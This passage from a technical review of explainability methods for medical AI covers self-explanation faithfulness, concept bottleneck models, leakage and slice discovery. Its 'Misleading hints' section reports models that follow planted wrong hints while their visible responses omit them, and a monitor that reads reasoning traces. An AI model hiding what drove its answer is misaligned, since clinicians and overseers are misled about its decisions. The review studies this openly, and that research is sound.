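An answer can also change for reasons unrelated to the missing fact. Rewording a question without removing anything changed the answers of OpenBioLLM, a small medical model, 51% of the time, while removing a concept it had cited changed them only 28% of the time. A developer who runs this test should therefore repeat the unaltered question and try harmless rewordings before attributing a change to the missing fact.

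### Misleading hints

Planting a hint avoids the problem of redundant evidence, because the developer knows what changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues added a line stating that a wrong option was correct. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Explanations from GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while about half of Claude's did.

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, ran a larger test with GPT-5.4 and two open models on 8,627 questions. They added either a made-up clinical claim that supported a wrong answer or a bare assertion that this answer was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer 21% of the time after the claim and 49% after the assertion. The same error can occur in practice when a language model reads notes in which doctors have copied a mistaken diagnosis from one to the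 next.

Reasoning models write out a chain of steps, called a reasoning trace, before their visible response. On a subset of 1,153 questions, the traces mentioned the planted sentence in 81% to 98% of cases. The visible responses often left it out:

| Model | Responses that omit the made-up claim | Responses that omit the bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| R1-14B (small, open) | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b (large, open) | 54% | 93% |
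| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 87% |

The models were therefore most likely to follow the kind of hint that their responses were least likely to mention. When GPT-5.4's response didn't mention the assertion, the model had chosen the wrong answer 61% of the time. A clinician usually sees only the response, because the companies behind the leading models withhold the full trace. Given an open model's trace and guidance on what to look for, a language model caught 78% of the misled decisions and raised false alarms on 5% of the others. It caught at most 32% when it read only the responses.

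How much the written steps matter also depends on the model and the task. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) tests this by changing a model's activations instead of its text. By this measure, 76.9% of the written steps affected the answer in Qwen3-4B, compared with 54.8% in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. In the smaller model, the figure fell from 68% for two-step problems to 30% for six-step ones. The usual test, editing the text, gave 88.2% for Qwen3-4B, so it can make reasoning look more faithful than it is.

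### Do self-explanations help predict the model?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, judge explanations by whether they help someone predict the model's other answers. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets. In one dataset, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. Other language models then predict its answer for a patient who differs in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

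$$\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here A is the predictors' accuracy. If an explanation raises it from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

Explanations from all 18 models helped, with scores from 11% to 37%. The average score was 43% for diabetes cases but only 6% for moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. Mayne and colleagues also found that 5% to 15% of explanations misled every predictor. In breast cancer cases, this happened more often when only one of the two patients had received radiation therapy.

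Part of the benefit comes from having any sensible explanation. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a self-explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the score fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This suggests that self-explanations contain some information about a model's decisions that another model's explanations lack, but that much of what helps prediction is ordinary reasoning about the case. Similarly, Hong and Roth found that one model's written reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and of other models' answers by about 18.

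These results are compatible with the failures on medical questions, because an explanation can help predict the model's answers for most similar patients and still omit the hint that decided its answer in the current case. The predictors in both studies were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also used human judges, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

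### Explanations of skin disease for the public and for doctors

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared how different explanations affect diagnosis. They showed each participant 12 photographs and randomly assigned one of four kinds of help: the classifier's prediction with its confidence, or the same prediction with a Grad-CAM heatmap, with similar images that carried the predicted label, or with written reasons. GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, wrote the reasons, but a separate classifier made the predictions. The text could therefore describe the skin accurately without explaining how the classifier worked.

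In the first experiment, 623 members of the public decided whether each photograph showed a melanoma or a mole. The classifier was right about 10 of the 12. Its help raised their accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, but the effect depended on whether the classifier was right:

| Explanation | Change when the AI was right (points) | Change when the AI was wrong (points) | Overall change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
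| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The overall differences between explanations were not statistically significant, but the language model's text did significantly more harm than a bare prediction when the classifier was wrong. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation supported the error with the claim that the mole's two halves didn't match. This asymmetry was partly visible, so a person without medical training had little reason to doubt the explanation. The public also trusted the text when dermatologists had rated it as poor.

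If the effects in the table were the same for other classifiers, giving written reasons would work better on average than giving only a prediction when the classifier was right more than about 58% of the time, but not below that. Even then, the average would not show the cases in which a patient is sent home because of a wrong but persuasive explanation.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians did a harder task, typing up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. The classifier was correct about 79% of the time. Without its help, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct in only 11.5% of cases. With its help, their accuracy rose by an average of 21.5 percentage points. The gain was smallest, at 17.7 points, when the prediction came with written reasons. It was about 8 points larger when physicians saw the prediction alone, but this difference was not statistically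 significant.

Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not have fallen far. A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is better evidence that expertise protects people from wrong predictions. The students relied more on the AI than the physicians did, and a larger proportion of them were right only when the AI was right.

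The written reasons did help the physicians judge their own certainty. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with the reasons and 0.08 without AI. Physicians with written reasons also seemed to rely more on the AI when they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis. The proportion who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points. A team could reduce this reliance by asking experts for their own judgement first.

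### Follow-up questions and objections

Experts can ask a language model questions, which is its main advantage over a heatmap. The senior doctor in the Zurich study, for example, had questions but couldn't get the answers from the heatmap. In TalkToModel, an earlier system that He and Martens describe, users ask further questions about an explanation in conversation. Developers can also save these conversations and see which explanations experts reject, and why.

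An expert's objection is most useful when the developer can turn it into an experiment. If a dermatologist suspects that a note about a previous biopsy determined the model's answer, the developer can delete the note and rerun the case several times to see whether the answer changes. Asking the model whether the note mattered is quicker, but the reply is another explanation written by the model.

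*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to automate such experiments. In one example, 26 of 30 responses from the language model Gemma misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code could produce. The investigating model's hypothesis was that the names "max" and "min" caused the error. After it renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. A full investigation of 5 to 15 experiments costs about one to two dollars.

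Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on the results. The models became considerably better at predicting whether a specific edit would change their answers, including on kinds of prompts not in the training data. Training them to explain their behaviour in open-ended prose gave weaker, mixed results. An expert may therefore get a more reliable reply to "Would your answer change without the biopsy note?" than to "Why did you choose melanoma?". The developer can check the reply to the first question by removing the note.

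There is less evidence for conversations with experts. Van den Bulck and colleagues cite an earlier study in which both lay people and domain experts preferred written summaries to the original attributions, but a preference doesn't show that the experts understood the model better. Mayne and colleagues count conversation among the advantages of self-explanations, yet their predictors read a single explanation and could not ask questions. In Karvonen and colleagues' investigations, a language model chose the questions rather than an expert. A direct test would let clinicians question a model and record their objections. It would then measure whether they and the developers predict the model's errors on new patients better than a team that saw only the first explanation.

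## Checking that a term means the same to the model and to the expert

A dermatologist's term can appear in a bottleneck model, a TCAV score or a written explanation and still refer to something other than what the dermatologist means by it. If a model displays "atypical pigment network: present" because there is a ruler in the photograph, the dermatologist and the developer may agree on what the output means and both misunderstand the model. High test accuracy doesn't rule this out, because rulers may predict the network well in the test photographs.

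### What a match requires

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, use "alignment" to mean a match between a model's value and an expert's concept. They imagine an expert with a knob for each concept and a display of the model's values. Turning a knob changes one property of the input, for example by making a pigment network more irregular. If the expert can work out which value belongs to which knob, each value can take its knob's name.

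This works under two conditions. The value must stay the same as long as the concept does, whatever else changes. And when the concept increases, the value must on average always move in the same direction. In symbols,

$$m=\mu(h,\varepsilon)$$

where m is the model's value, h is the expert's concept, ε is random noise, and the average of μ always rises or always falls as h increases. Nothing else about the photograph appears in the brackets, so a ruler cannot affect m. Without the second condition, a value could depend only on the pigment network and still be 0.2 for no network, 0.9 for a slight one and 0.4 for a severe one, which no dermatologist could interpret.

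The model's use of a term also has to match the expert's in new settings. Marconato and colleagues describe a model trained to report the shape and size of white figures that were always in the centre of the image. When the figures moved towards the corners, the values for shape and size also carried information about the figures' position.

Some concepts should change together. A metal's colour changes as it heats up, so a value for colour should change when someone adjusts the temperature setting. The expert has to say which concepts naturally affect each other before the team treats a joint change as an error.

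Whether a term matches always depends on whose concept it is compared with. A match doesn't guarantee that an explanation is faithful, because the explanation can use every term as the expert does and still be wrong about what the model relies on. The match also doesn't need to be perfect. Marconato and colleagues note that people communicate well despite small differences in meaning, and that only the concepts that appear in explanations have to match.

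### Two scores that both read as "present"

Leakage is a common reason a match fails. Suppose a model scores 200 lesions for atypical pigment network, and all 200 have one. Half are melanomas, which score 0.9, and half are moles, which score 0.6. The screen shows "present" for any score above 0.5, so the model is right about the concept every time. But the predictor can use the difference between 0.6 and 0.9 to identify the melanomas. Joint training can produce such a gap, and the extra 0.3 might come from rulers beside the melanomas.

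If the predictor multiplies the score by 10, subtracts 7.5 and applies the logistic function, it gives these probabilities of melanoma:

| Lesion | Screen shows | Concept score | Probability of melanoma | After a dermatologist sets the concept to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | Present | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mole | Present | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.92 |

A dermatologist who sets the mole's value to 1 only confirms what the screen already shows, but the diagnosis changes from mole to melanoma. The correction erases the hidden information and leaves the predictor with a value it has learned to associate with cancer.

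### Measuring leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines this kind of leakage as

$$I(\hat C;Y)>I(C;Y)$$

Here C is the expert's label for a concept, Ĉ is the model's value for it, Y is the final label, and I is mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity gives about another. Among the 200 lesions, the label "present" gives no information about the diagnosis, while the score determines it completely and so gives one bit.

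Developers can rarely calculate these quantities exactly, so they use simpler tests. In one, they round the soft scores to hard ones, so that 0.6 and 0.9 both become 1, and retrain the predictor. Its accuracy on the 200 lesions would fall from 100% to 50%. But a score of 0.6 can also reflect real uncertainty, perhaps because a photograph is blurred, and rounding removes that too. Comparing the scores with the experts' labels, as in the test that revealed the soft models' problem on PartImageNet, is more conclusive.

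Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, turn this comparison into a leakage score. They begin with the concepts least related to the final label, which should be nearly useless for predicting it, and add the others one at a time. At each step, they measure how much better the model's concept values predict the final label than the human concept labels do. The score is the average advantage, scaled from 0 to 1.

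On a task that predicts a celebrity's gender from facial features, a model trained on human concept labels had a leakage score of 0.41, and four models with machine-made labels scored between 0.42 and 0.99. On birds, the model with human labels leaked more than the others, scoring 0.10 while they scored 0.01 to 0.02. Human labels therefore don't prevent leakage. A low score isn't always good either, since concept values that carry little information also score low.

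*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two further tests. The first scrambles the concept values so that they no longer match the images. Accuracy should then fall to chance (10% for ten classes), and anything higher indicates leakage. The second supplies the correct value for every concept. If accuracy drops, the predictor was using information that the correct values don't contain. A model that used machine-made labels leaked strongly, because its predictor could determine the class from the continuous scores.

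### The case for allowing leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that useful models often need some leakage, though most researchers treat it as a defect. Labelling many concepts is expensive, and nobody can list in advance every concept that a future task will require. Most lists are therefore incomplete, and a model without leakage loses some accuracy as a result. Few people would accept a large loss of accuracy for a cleaner explanation, so insisting on models without leakage would make the approach impractical.

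The alternative, "benign leakage", has to meet two conditions. Sufficiency means that the unnamed part of the model's representation holds all the information about the final label that the listed concepts lack. Localization means that the information about each concept is in the value that an expert changes when correcting that concept. To encourage both, developers penalize the model during training for any output error that remains when every concept has its correct value.

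Espinosa Zarlenga tested this with bird photographs and only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. A leaky model with 22 named values and 500 unnamed ones identified 73.3% of the birds, while a model designed to avoid leakage identified 47.6%. The two detected the concepts about equally well, with AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939. The leaky model also did better overall as a program corrected its concepts. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted values for each species. Two models without leakage, trained from different random starting points, shared 4.5. Without the added penalty, the leaky model's overlap was only 2.0.

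Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that critics who call leaky models uninterpretable need to define the word, because the usual measures don't support their claim. An explanation that covers part of a decision is still useful.

This is a good argument for accuracy, but a weaker one for shared understanding. Nearly 26 percentage points of accuracy came from 500 values that have no names, so an expert can't tell when that contribution will fail. The overlap in the largest weights doesn't remove the problem, since hundreds of small weights can add up to more than five large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate worry but sets them aside as a general problem of neural networks. They are a central problem for a team assessing a melanoma model, because the model's reliance on a ruler in the image could easily go unnoticed among the unnamed values.

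### Corrections that make the output worse

Espinosa Zarlenga also co-authored a reply, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which proves that the two conditions do not make corrections safe. A model can meet localization exactly and come as close as desired to sufficiency, yet a correct intervention can still increase its error by any amount. The conditions describe where the information is, but not how the predictor uses it. The predictor may have learned to combine a concept's typical errors with the unnamed values. If an expert corrects the concept but the unnamed values stay the same, the predictor may receive a combination that never occurred in training.

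Experts also rarely correct every concept, and correcting only some of them can make a prediction worse even without leakage. The invented knee model described earlier had weights of 2.0 for bone spurs and 3.0 for narrowing, with a bias of −2.5. Suppose a patient without severe arthritis has spurs but no narrowing, and the model detects narrowing but no spurs. It gives a 0.62 probability of severe arthritis. When the clinician correctly adds the spurs, the probability rises to 0.92. It falls to 0.38 only after the clinician also removes the narrowing.

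Verghese and colleagues measured how often this happens with birds. They drew up 80 lists of 50 concepts, and a program corrected the concepts in 512 different orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, the models' average error was lower after all 50 corrections than before any. But in 91.2% of the orders, it rose above its starting level at some point. A second penalty, for any single correction that increases the error, reduced this share to 51.4% and made the largest increases about 93% smaller. Accuracy before any corrections stayed at about 78%. Corrections did harm more often when the list of concepts left out more of what mattered.

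Many of these increases were tiny, and they are averages over many photographs, so they don't show how badly one correction could affect one patient. The program also always supplied the correct value, whereas a real expert would sometimes be wrong.

### Concepts that always occur together

Concepts that occur together make TCAV's directions hard to separate, and they can also cause a model trained on concept labels to confuse them. Suppose 100 training images show both a blue-white veil and irregular streaks, and another 100 show neither. A model that detects only the veil, but reports both concepts whenever it does, will be 100% accurate on these images and will miss the streaks in a lesion that has no veil.

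A developer can find this problem before training by counting how many images have each combination of concepts. If no image has streaks without a veil, the model can't learn the difference from the data. The dermatologist can then say whether such lesions exist and where to find photographs of them.

Debole and colleagues give similar examples from faces, such as a value for a fringe that also depends on hair colour, or a beard that the model predicts because the person is bald. To measure this mixing, they train a second model to recover the human labels from the first model's values. The score is 1 if each value gives information about only one concept. On faces, the score was 0.74 for the model trained on human labels and 0.21 to 0.39 for those trained on machine-made labels.

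### Labels from a model that lacks the specialist's criterion

A vision-language model can connect a word with pictures without applying the criterion that a specialist would. Debole and colleagues compared labels from three such models with human labels. Besides CLIP, they tested Grounding DINO, which locates described objects in an image, and LLaVA, which answers questions about one. The table gives precision and then recall:

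| Labelling model | Computer-generated shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32%, 30% | 58%, 65% | 53%, 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18%, 64% | 56%, 54% | 97%, 90% |
| LLaVA | 13%, 13% | 69%, 67% | 92%, 66% |

All three did worst on simple shapes and colours, which any person could label. Debole and colleagues suspect that the computer-generated images were too unlike the models' training data, and the same could be true of some medical scans. Grounding DINO was excellent on birds but poor on faces, so a good result on one collection of images is weak evidence of how a model will do on another. On faces, one model that learned from CLIP's scores predicted gender slightly better than the model with human labels (F1 of 0.99 against 0.95), although its concept predictions were much worse (0.41 against 0.75).

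Some of the reasons a machine supplies make no sense to a dermatologist. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) shows two existing systems that classified a skin lesion as melanoma. One system's main reason was "cancer", which merely restates the diagnosis, and the other's was "magnesium".

A wrong name is harder to notice when it sounds plausible. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) reports that its named concepts for skin lesions often followed a lesion's shape and surroundings, even though it used a vision-language model built for medicine. Dermatologists give more weight to the structures inside the lesion.

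Developers sometimes loosen the criterion for counting a concept as present themselves. In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025), GPT-4o checked whether the concepts that a model reported were in the image, and was instructed to lean towards "present" if unsure. A dermatologist who marks a pigment network only when it is clearly visible would confirm fewer of the reported concepts.

A team should find out who or what labelled its data. According to *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (2026), experts made or checked the labels in the skin image collections SkinCon and DermaCon-IN, while an image-text model produced those in MILK10k.

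### When experts' labels vary between patients

Expert labels also have problems. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) examined the ten datasets used most often for bottleneck models. They judged that eight contain subjective concepts and six have errors or uncertainty in their labels.

SkinCon is one of those six. In *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) compared its labels for light and dark skin within the same disease. The odds that annotators had marked erythema, or redness, were 0.17 times as high on dark skin as on light skin. If they marked it in 50% of a disease's images on light skin, they would mark it in about 15% on dark skin. A model trained on these labels repeated the pattern on new images, with an odds ratio of 0.25.

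The likely reason is that erythema often looks violet or dusky on dark skin. Li and colleagues could not confirm that the annotators had missed it, because they checked the annotations against captions that dermatologists had written from the same photographs. They also had only 242 images of dark skin.

Standard software for finding label errors would not have solved the problem. Three methods were worse at finding possible omissions (AUCs of 0.48 to 0.65) than a baseline that used only the name of the disease (0.72). One of them flagged "erythema present" as a likely error three to four times as often on dark skin as on light skin, so a reviewer who followed its suggestions might have deleted correct labels. A dermatologist who corrects the model from the photograph alone may also overlook redness on dark skin.

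### Showing what a concept looks like to the model

In an ordinary bottleneck model, users see a concept's name and value but not what the model counts as an example of it. In *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) add example images called prototypes. Software cuts a photograph into parts and matches each part to the most similar prototype. The model then assigns the part the concepts listed for that prototype. Users can look through the prototypes and remove or relabel any that are wrong.

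To test this, Colamonaco and colleagues trained a model on pictures of coloured digits with some deliberately wrong labels. Some of the resulting prototypes were wrong, such as an image of a 1 that the model listed as a 5. Removing them raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and relabelling them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. On faces, the method detected concepts slightly less accurately than an ordinary bottleneck model (78.5% against 81.3%).

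A dermatologist would quickly notice a ruler among the prototypes for "pigment network". Subtle errors would be harder to spot, and a larger set of prototypes takes longer to check.

### A test to run together

A developer and an expert can combine these ideas into one test. None of the papers above had a developer and a domain expert carry out all its steps together, so its practical value is unproven. Before they start, the expert writes down what counts as an example of the concept and labels the test cases without seeing the model's values.

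The developer and the expert begin with matched pairs of images. In some pairs, only the concept differs. In others, the concept is equally clear in both images, but something else differs, such as the presence of a ruler, the lighting or the diagnosis. The developer compares the model's scores for the concept, because the label "present" would hide the difference between 0.6 and 0.9. If the model fails on 10% of such pairs, a test with 30 pairs has a 96% chance of revealing at least one failure. If it fails on 5%, the chance is 79%.

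Next, the developer and the expert edit one property at a time and see which scores change. For example, an engineer can add impacts at 108 Hz to a recording of a healthy bearing. Adding a pigment network to a skin image is harder, as DeGrave and colleagues found, but removing a ruler may be easier. The expert should check a mix of edited and untouched images for unintended changes. If the model's concept values can be edited, the expert also corrects them one by one while the developer records each change in the output.

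Finally, they repeat the test with cases from another site and compare results across patient groups. For this step, the expert may need more than the photograph, such as notes from an in-person examination.

| Result | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The score stays the same when the concept changes | The model doesn't detect the concept, or the edit failed | Try real photographs with and without the concept |
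| The score changes when only a ruler or the lighting changes | The value mixes the concept with something else | Train on images that separate the two |
| Two scores always change together | The training data never separated the concepts, or one really affects the other | Ask the expert which is true, and look for cases with only one |
| The score depends on the diagnosis although the concept looks the same | Leakage | Pass only yes or no to the predictor, and measure the lost accuracy |
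| A correct intervention makes the output worse | Leakage, or another concept is still wrong | Correct the other concepts and check again |
| The term works at one site but not at another | The sites photograph or label cases differently | Have the same experts label cases from both sites |

Sometimes the simplest fix is to rename the term. If the score for "atypical pigment network" turns out to be high for dark, irregular lesions in general, the developer can rename it "dark, irregular lesion". The dermatologist will then know what the value means and won't try to correct it by looking for a network.

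## Finding weak points and telling experts about them

When a developer and an expert mean the same thing by a term, they can use it to describe where a model fails. A slice is a subset of cases that share a describable property, such as photographs of skin with pen marks, and a team measures performance on it separately. A model that is right 90% of the time overall may do far worse on one slice, and an expert who knows this can take more care with those cases.

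### Measuring one slice

Suppose a dermatologist suspects that pen marks confuse a melanoma classifier. The team has 1,000 test photographs, and the classifier gets 100 of them wrong. The dermatologist finds marks in 80 of the photographs, and these account for 28 of the errors:

| Photographs | Number | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pen marks | 80 | 28 | 65% |
| Without pen marks | 920 | 72 | 92% |
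| All | 1,000 | 100 | 90% |

The slice contains 8% of the photographs and 28% of the errors. With only 80 photographs, the measured accuracy could be some way from the true figure. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65\times0.35}{80}}\approx0.053$$

and two standard errors on either side give an approximate 95% interval of 54% to 76%. Even the top of this interval is far below 92%, so bad luck is a very unlikely explanation.

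The ink may still not be the cause, because doctors mark the lesions that worry them, and those lesions may be harder to classify even without ink. *SubROC* (2025), a method for finding groups on which a classifier does unusually well or badly, compares each group with 1,000 random subsets of the same size and class balance. This comparison would show whether the classifier does worse on the marked photographs only because they include more melanomas, but not whether those melanomas are harder to recognise. To test the ink itself, the developer has to remove it from the images and run the classifier again.

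### Searching for slices that nobody proposed

Experts can propose slices only for problems they suspect. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), an influential early search method, was developed for cases where nobody had recorded the relevant property. The paper gives the example of models that detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Many of the X-rays show a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The models learn to rely on the drain and often miss a collapsed lung in patients who do not yet have a drain.

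Domino works in three steps. A vision-language model such as CLIP first turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Software then looks for groups of images that resemble each other and on which the classifier made the same kind of mistake. It chooses the groups that maximise

$$\sum_i\log\sum_j P(S_j)\,P(u_i\mid S_j)\,\bigl[P(y_i\mid S_j)\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)\bigr]^{\gamma}$$

Here u is an image's embedding, y is its correct label, ŷ is the classifier's prediction, and S_j is group j. If γ is 0, the groups depend only on how the images look. A larger γ gives more weight to the labels and predictions, so collapsed lungs classified as healthy tend to form separate groups. Finally, the software looks for a phrase whose embedding fits the group.

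Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with a known weak slice, using everyday photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found the slice in 36% of settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, but a team that relied on it alone would still have missed most of the slices. It gave the slice's exact name in 35% of settings.

Later methods give language models a larger role. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) starts with the classifier's activations. For a classifier that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays, the software subtracts the average activations for missed cases from the average for detected ones. It converts the difference into an embedding that can be compared with text, and retrieves the 100 sentences from radiology reports that match it best. Several mention chest tubes. The language model GPT-4o reads the sentences, without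 seeing any images, and suggests properties that the classifier may depend on. The software then compares the classifier's accuracy on X-rays with and without each property. The classifier detected about 98% of collapsed lungs in patients with chest tubes and 31% in patients without them.

LADDER can also search the information stored with an image. For a model that detects breast cancer, it found a performance gap of 19.5 percentage points between patients aged 70 or over and younger ones, and a gap of 10 points between two formats for storing an image's brightness. A radiologist would have little reason to suspect the file format, but a developer would know where to look for the fault.

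A word can also mean more to a specialist than to a developer. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, extended Domino to radiology reports and to metadata, such as the direction of the X-ray. To describe a slice, their software finds words that are more common in its reports than in those of correctly classified patients with the same diagnosis. In one test, they deliberately corrupted the training labels of frontal X-rays, and the word that stood out was "portable". In practice, this word indicates a frontal X-ray taken from front to back, although it seems unrelated to the problem.

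Liu and colleagues planted three kinds of fault in chest X-ray classifiers and repeated each test 100 times. The table shows precision at 10, which is the share of the ten most typical cases in a discovered slice that belong to the planted one:

| Information used in the search | Reliance on medical devices | Too few side views in training | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
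| Images and metadata | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Reports and metadata | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Metadata | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| None (all errors together) | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Metadata worked best for side views because it records the view directly. No source of information was best for every fault, so a team that doesn't know what is wrong has reason to try several. The scores are optimistic because the search returned up to five slices and Liu and colleagues scored only the one closest to the planted fault. A team with a real model could not tell which slice that was.

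Weak points are easier to find in a concept bottleneck model because its concepts already have names. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) first finds the concepts whose correction would most change the output in misclassified cases. It then groups the errors by the model's values for those concepts and describes each group by the concepts that most determine which cases belong to it.

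The result can show which part of the model needs work. In one group, the model mistook land birds for water birds because it wrongly classified them as medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds, so the predictor had learned to rely on size. In another group, made up of blond men without big noses, the model recognised every listed concept but still gave the wrong answer. This combination appeared in only about 1.5% of the men's photographs but 22% of the women's. Developers can address the first fault by improving how the model recognises size, and the second by adding more examples of the rare combination.

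The method is limited by any weaknesses in its list of concepts. For example, if the list has no entry for pen marks, the method cannot label a group that way. It also groups only errors, so a description may fit many cases that the model gets right. Land birds photographed over water are a well-known difficult group in this dataset, but the model classified about 80% of them correctly.

### Why a slice found by searching needs fresh data

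A search through many properties can find a slice that looks weak only by chance. Suppose software tries 200 properties on the 1,000 skin photographs, and each is present in 80 photographs and unrelated to the others or to the errors. A typical slice will contain eight errors, but there is about an even chance that at least one will contain 16 or more. Accuracy on that slice would be 80% or less, but on new photographs with the same property it would be about 90%.

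The pen-mark slice has 28 errors, too many for chance to explain even after 200 attempts. But if a search had picked the slice because it was the worst, its measured accuracy of 65% would probably be too low. The team should write down the slice's definition, collect photographs not used in the search, and measure the accuracy again.

Small slices of data call for the most caution. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), which introduced the search tool Slice Finder, warns that many slices in a small sample look bad by chance. In its list of slices from a census dataset, two slices of 67 and 94 people showed larger effects than two slices of more than 12,000 people each.

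Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) show in *Measurement Under Selection* how much an apparent pattern can shrink on new questions. They looked for properties of test questions that were linked to a language model's errors. They also shuffled each property's yes and no labels among the questions to see what gaps chance could produce. In one search, the error rate was 36 percentage points lower for questions with a high density of named entities, a larger gap than for at least 95% of the shuffled properties. On questions held back from the search, the gap was 5 points.

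Fresh data can also fail to confirm a real weakness if there are too few cases. In simulations of audits with 150 to 160 questions, half of them held back, the method confirmed a true gap of 15 points less than 10% of the time. The confirmation rate reached about 80% only when the gap was 36 or 37 points. A team that finds no weak slices in a small test therefore can't conclude that there are none. In the skin example, a fresh set of 250 photographs would contain about 20 with pen marks. If the classifier again got 65% of them right, the interval would run from 44% to 86%.

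A team doesn't need a new statistical method for this. Repantis and colleagues also tried the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction that requires stronger evidence when a team tests more properties. It selected the same patterns as their own method at the same setting, and it produced fewer false reports when they removed all real patterns from the data.

Some recent tools include a statistical test, but the test can itself involve searching the data for a positive result. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose hypotheses about an object detector, such as that it misses bicycles at night. A vision-language model scores how well each object fits the hypothesis, and the software checks whether errors become more common as the score rises. On 21 kinds of detection error defined by computer-vision researchers, precision at 10 was 0.73, compared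 with 0.63 for the best alternative. By default, however, the software accepts a hypothesis if errors rise steeply enough in any one stretch of the ranked objects. A stretch can contain as few as five objects, so chance alone could produce such a rise.

### What people conclude from a slice

Many tools show people a group of images and leave them to work out what the images have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people reach the right conclusion. The researchers showed 15 computer-science students sets of 20 everyday photographs and asked them to describe a group of images on which an object-recognition model did badly. Some sets came from Domino, some from a similar tool called PlaneSpot, and some were random errors. The researchers then found new photographs that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy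 on them.

A description counted as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object. By this standard, 73% of the descriptions based on Domino were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

Descriptions that fitted the images well were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched the description, 60% of the descriptions were correct, almost the same as the 61% for all descriptions based on the two tools. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the tools pick out the errors within a group and leave out the successes. For example, a dermatologist who sees 20 photographs with pen marks, 18 of which the model misclassified, will blame the marks, even though the model may have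 classified hundreds of other marked photographs correctly.

Three students saw each set, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the sets from the two tools. For 30% of the sets, all three descriptions differed. A developer and a dermatologist could make use of such differences by writing down their descriptions separately and testing each on new cases. Johnson and colleagues also suggest tools should retrieve counterexamples, such as marked photographs that the model got right.

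Dermatologists might describe skin lesions more consistently than students describe everyday photographs, since dermatologists share a vocabulary. But a precise description in the right terms can still be wrong about the model, and the only way to find out is to test the description on new cases.

### Can an explanation reveal an unsuspected shortcut?

Searching for slices works only if the test data include cases where the shortcut fails. If every patient with a collapsed lung in a hospital's test set had a chest tube, the model in the LADDER experiment would detect about 98% of the cases, and its errors would not reveal the shortcut. An explanation still could in principle, because it also describes how the model reaches its correct answers.

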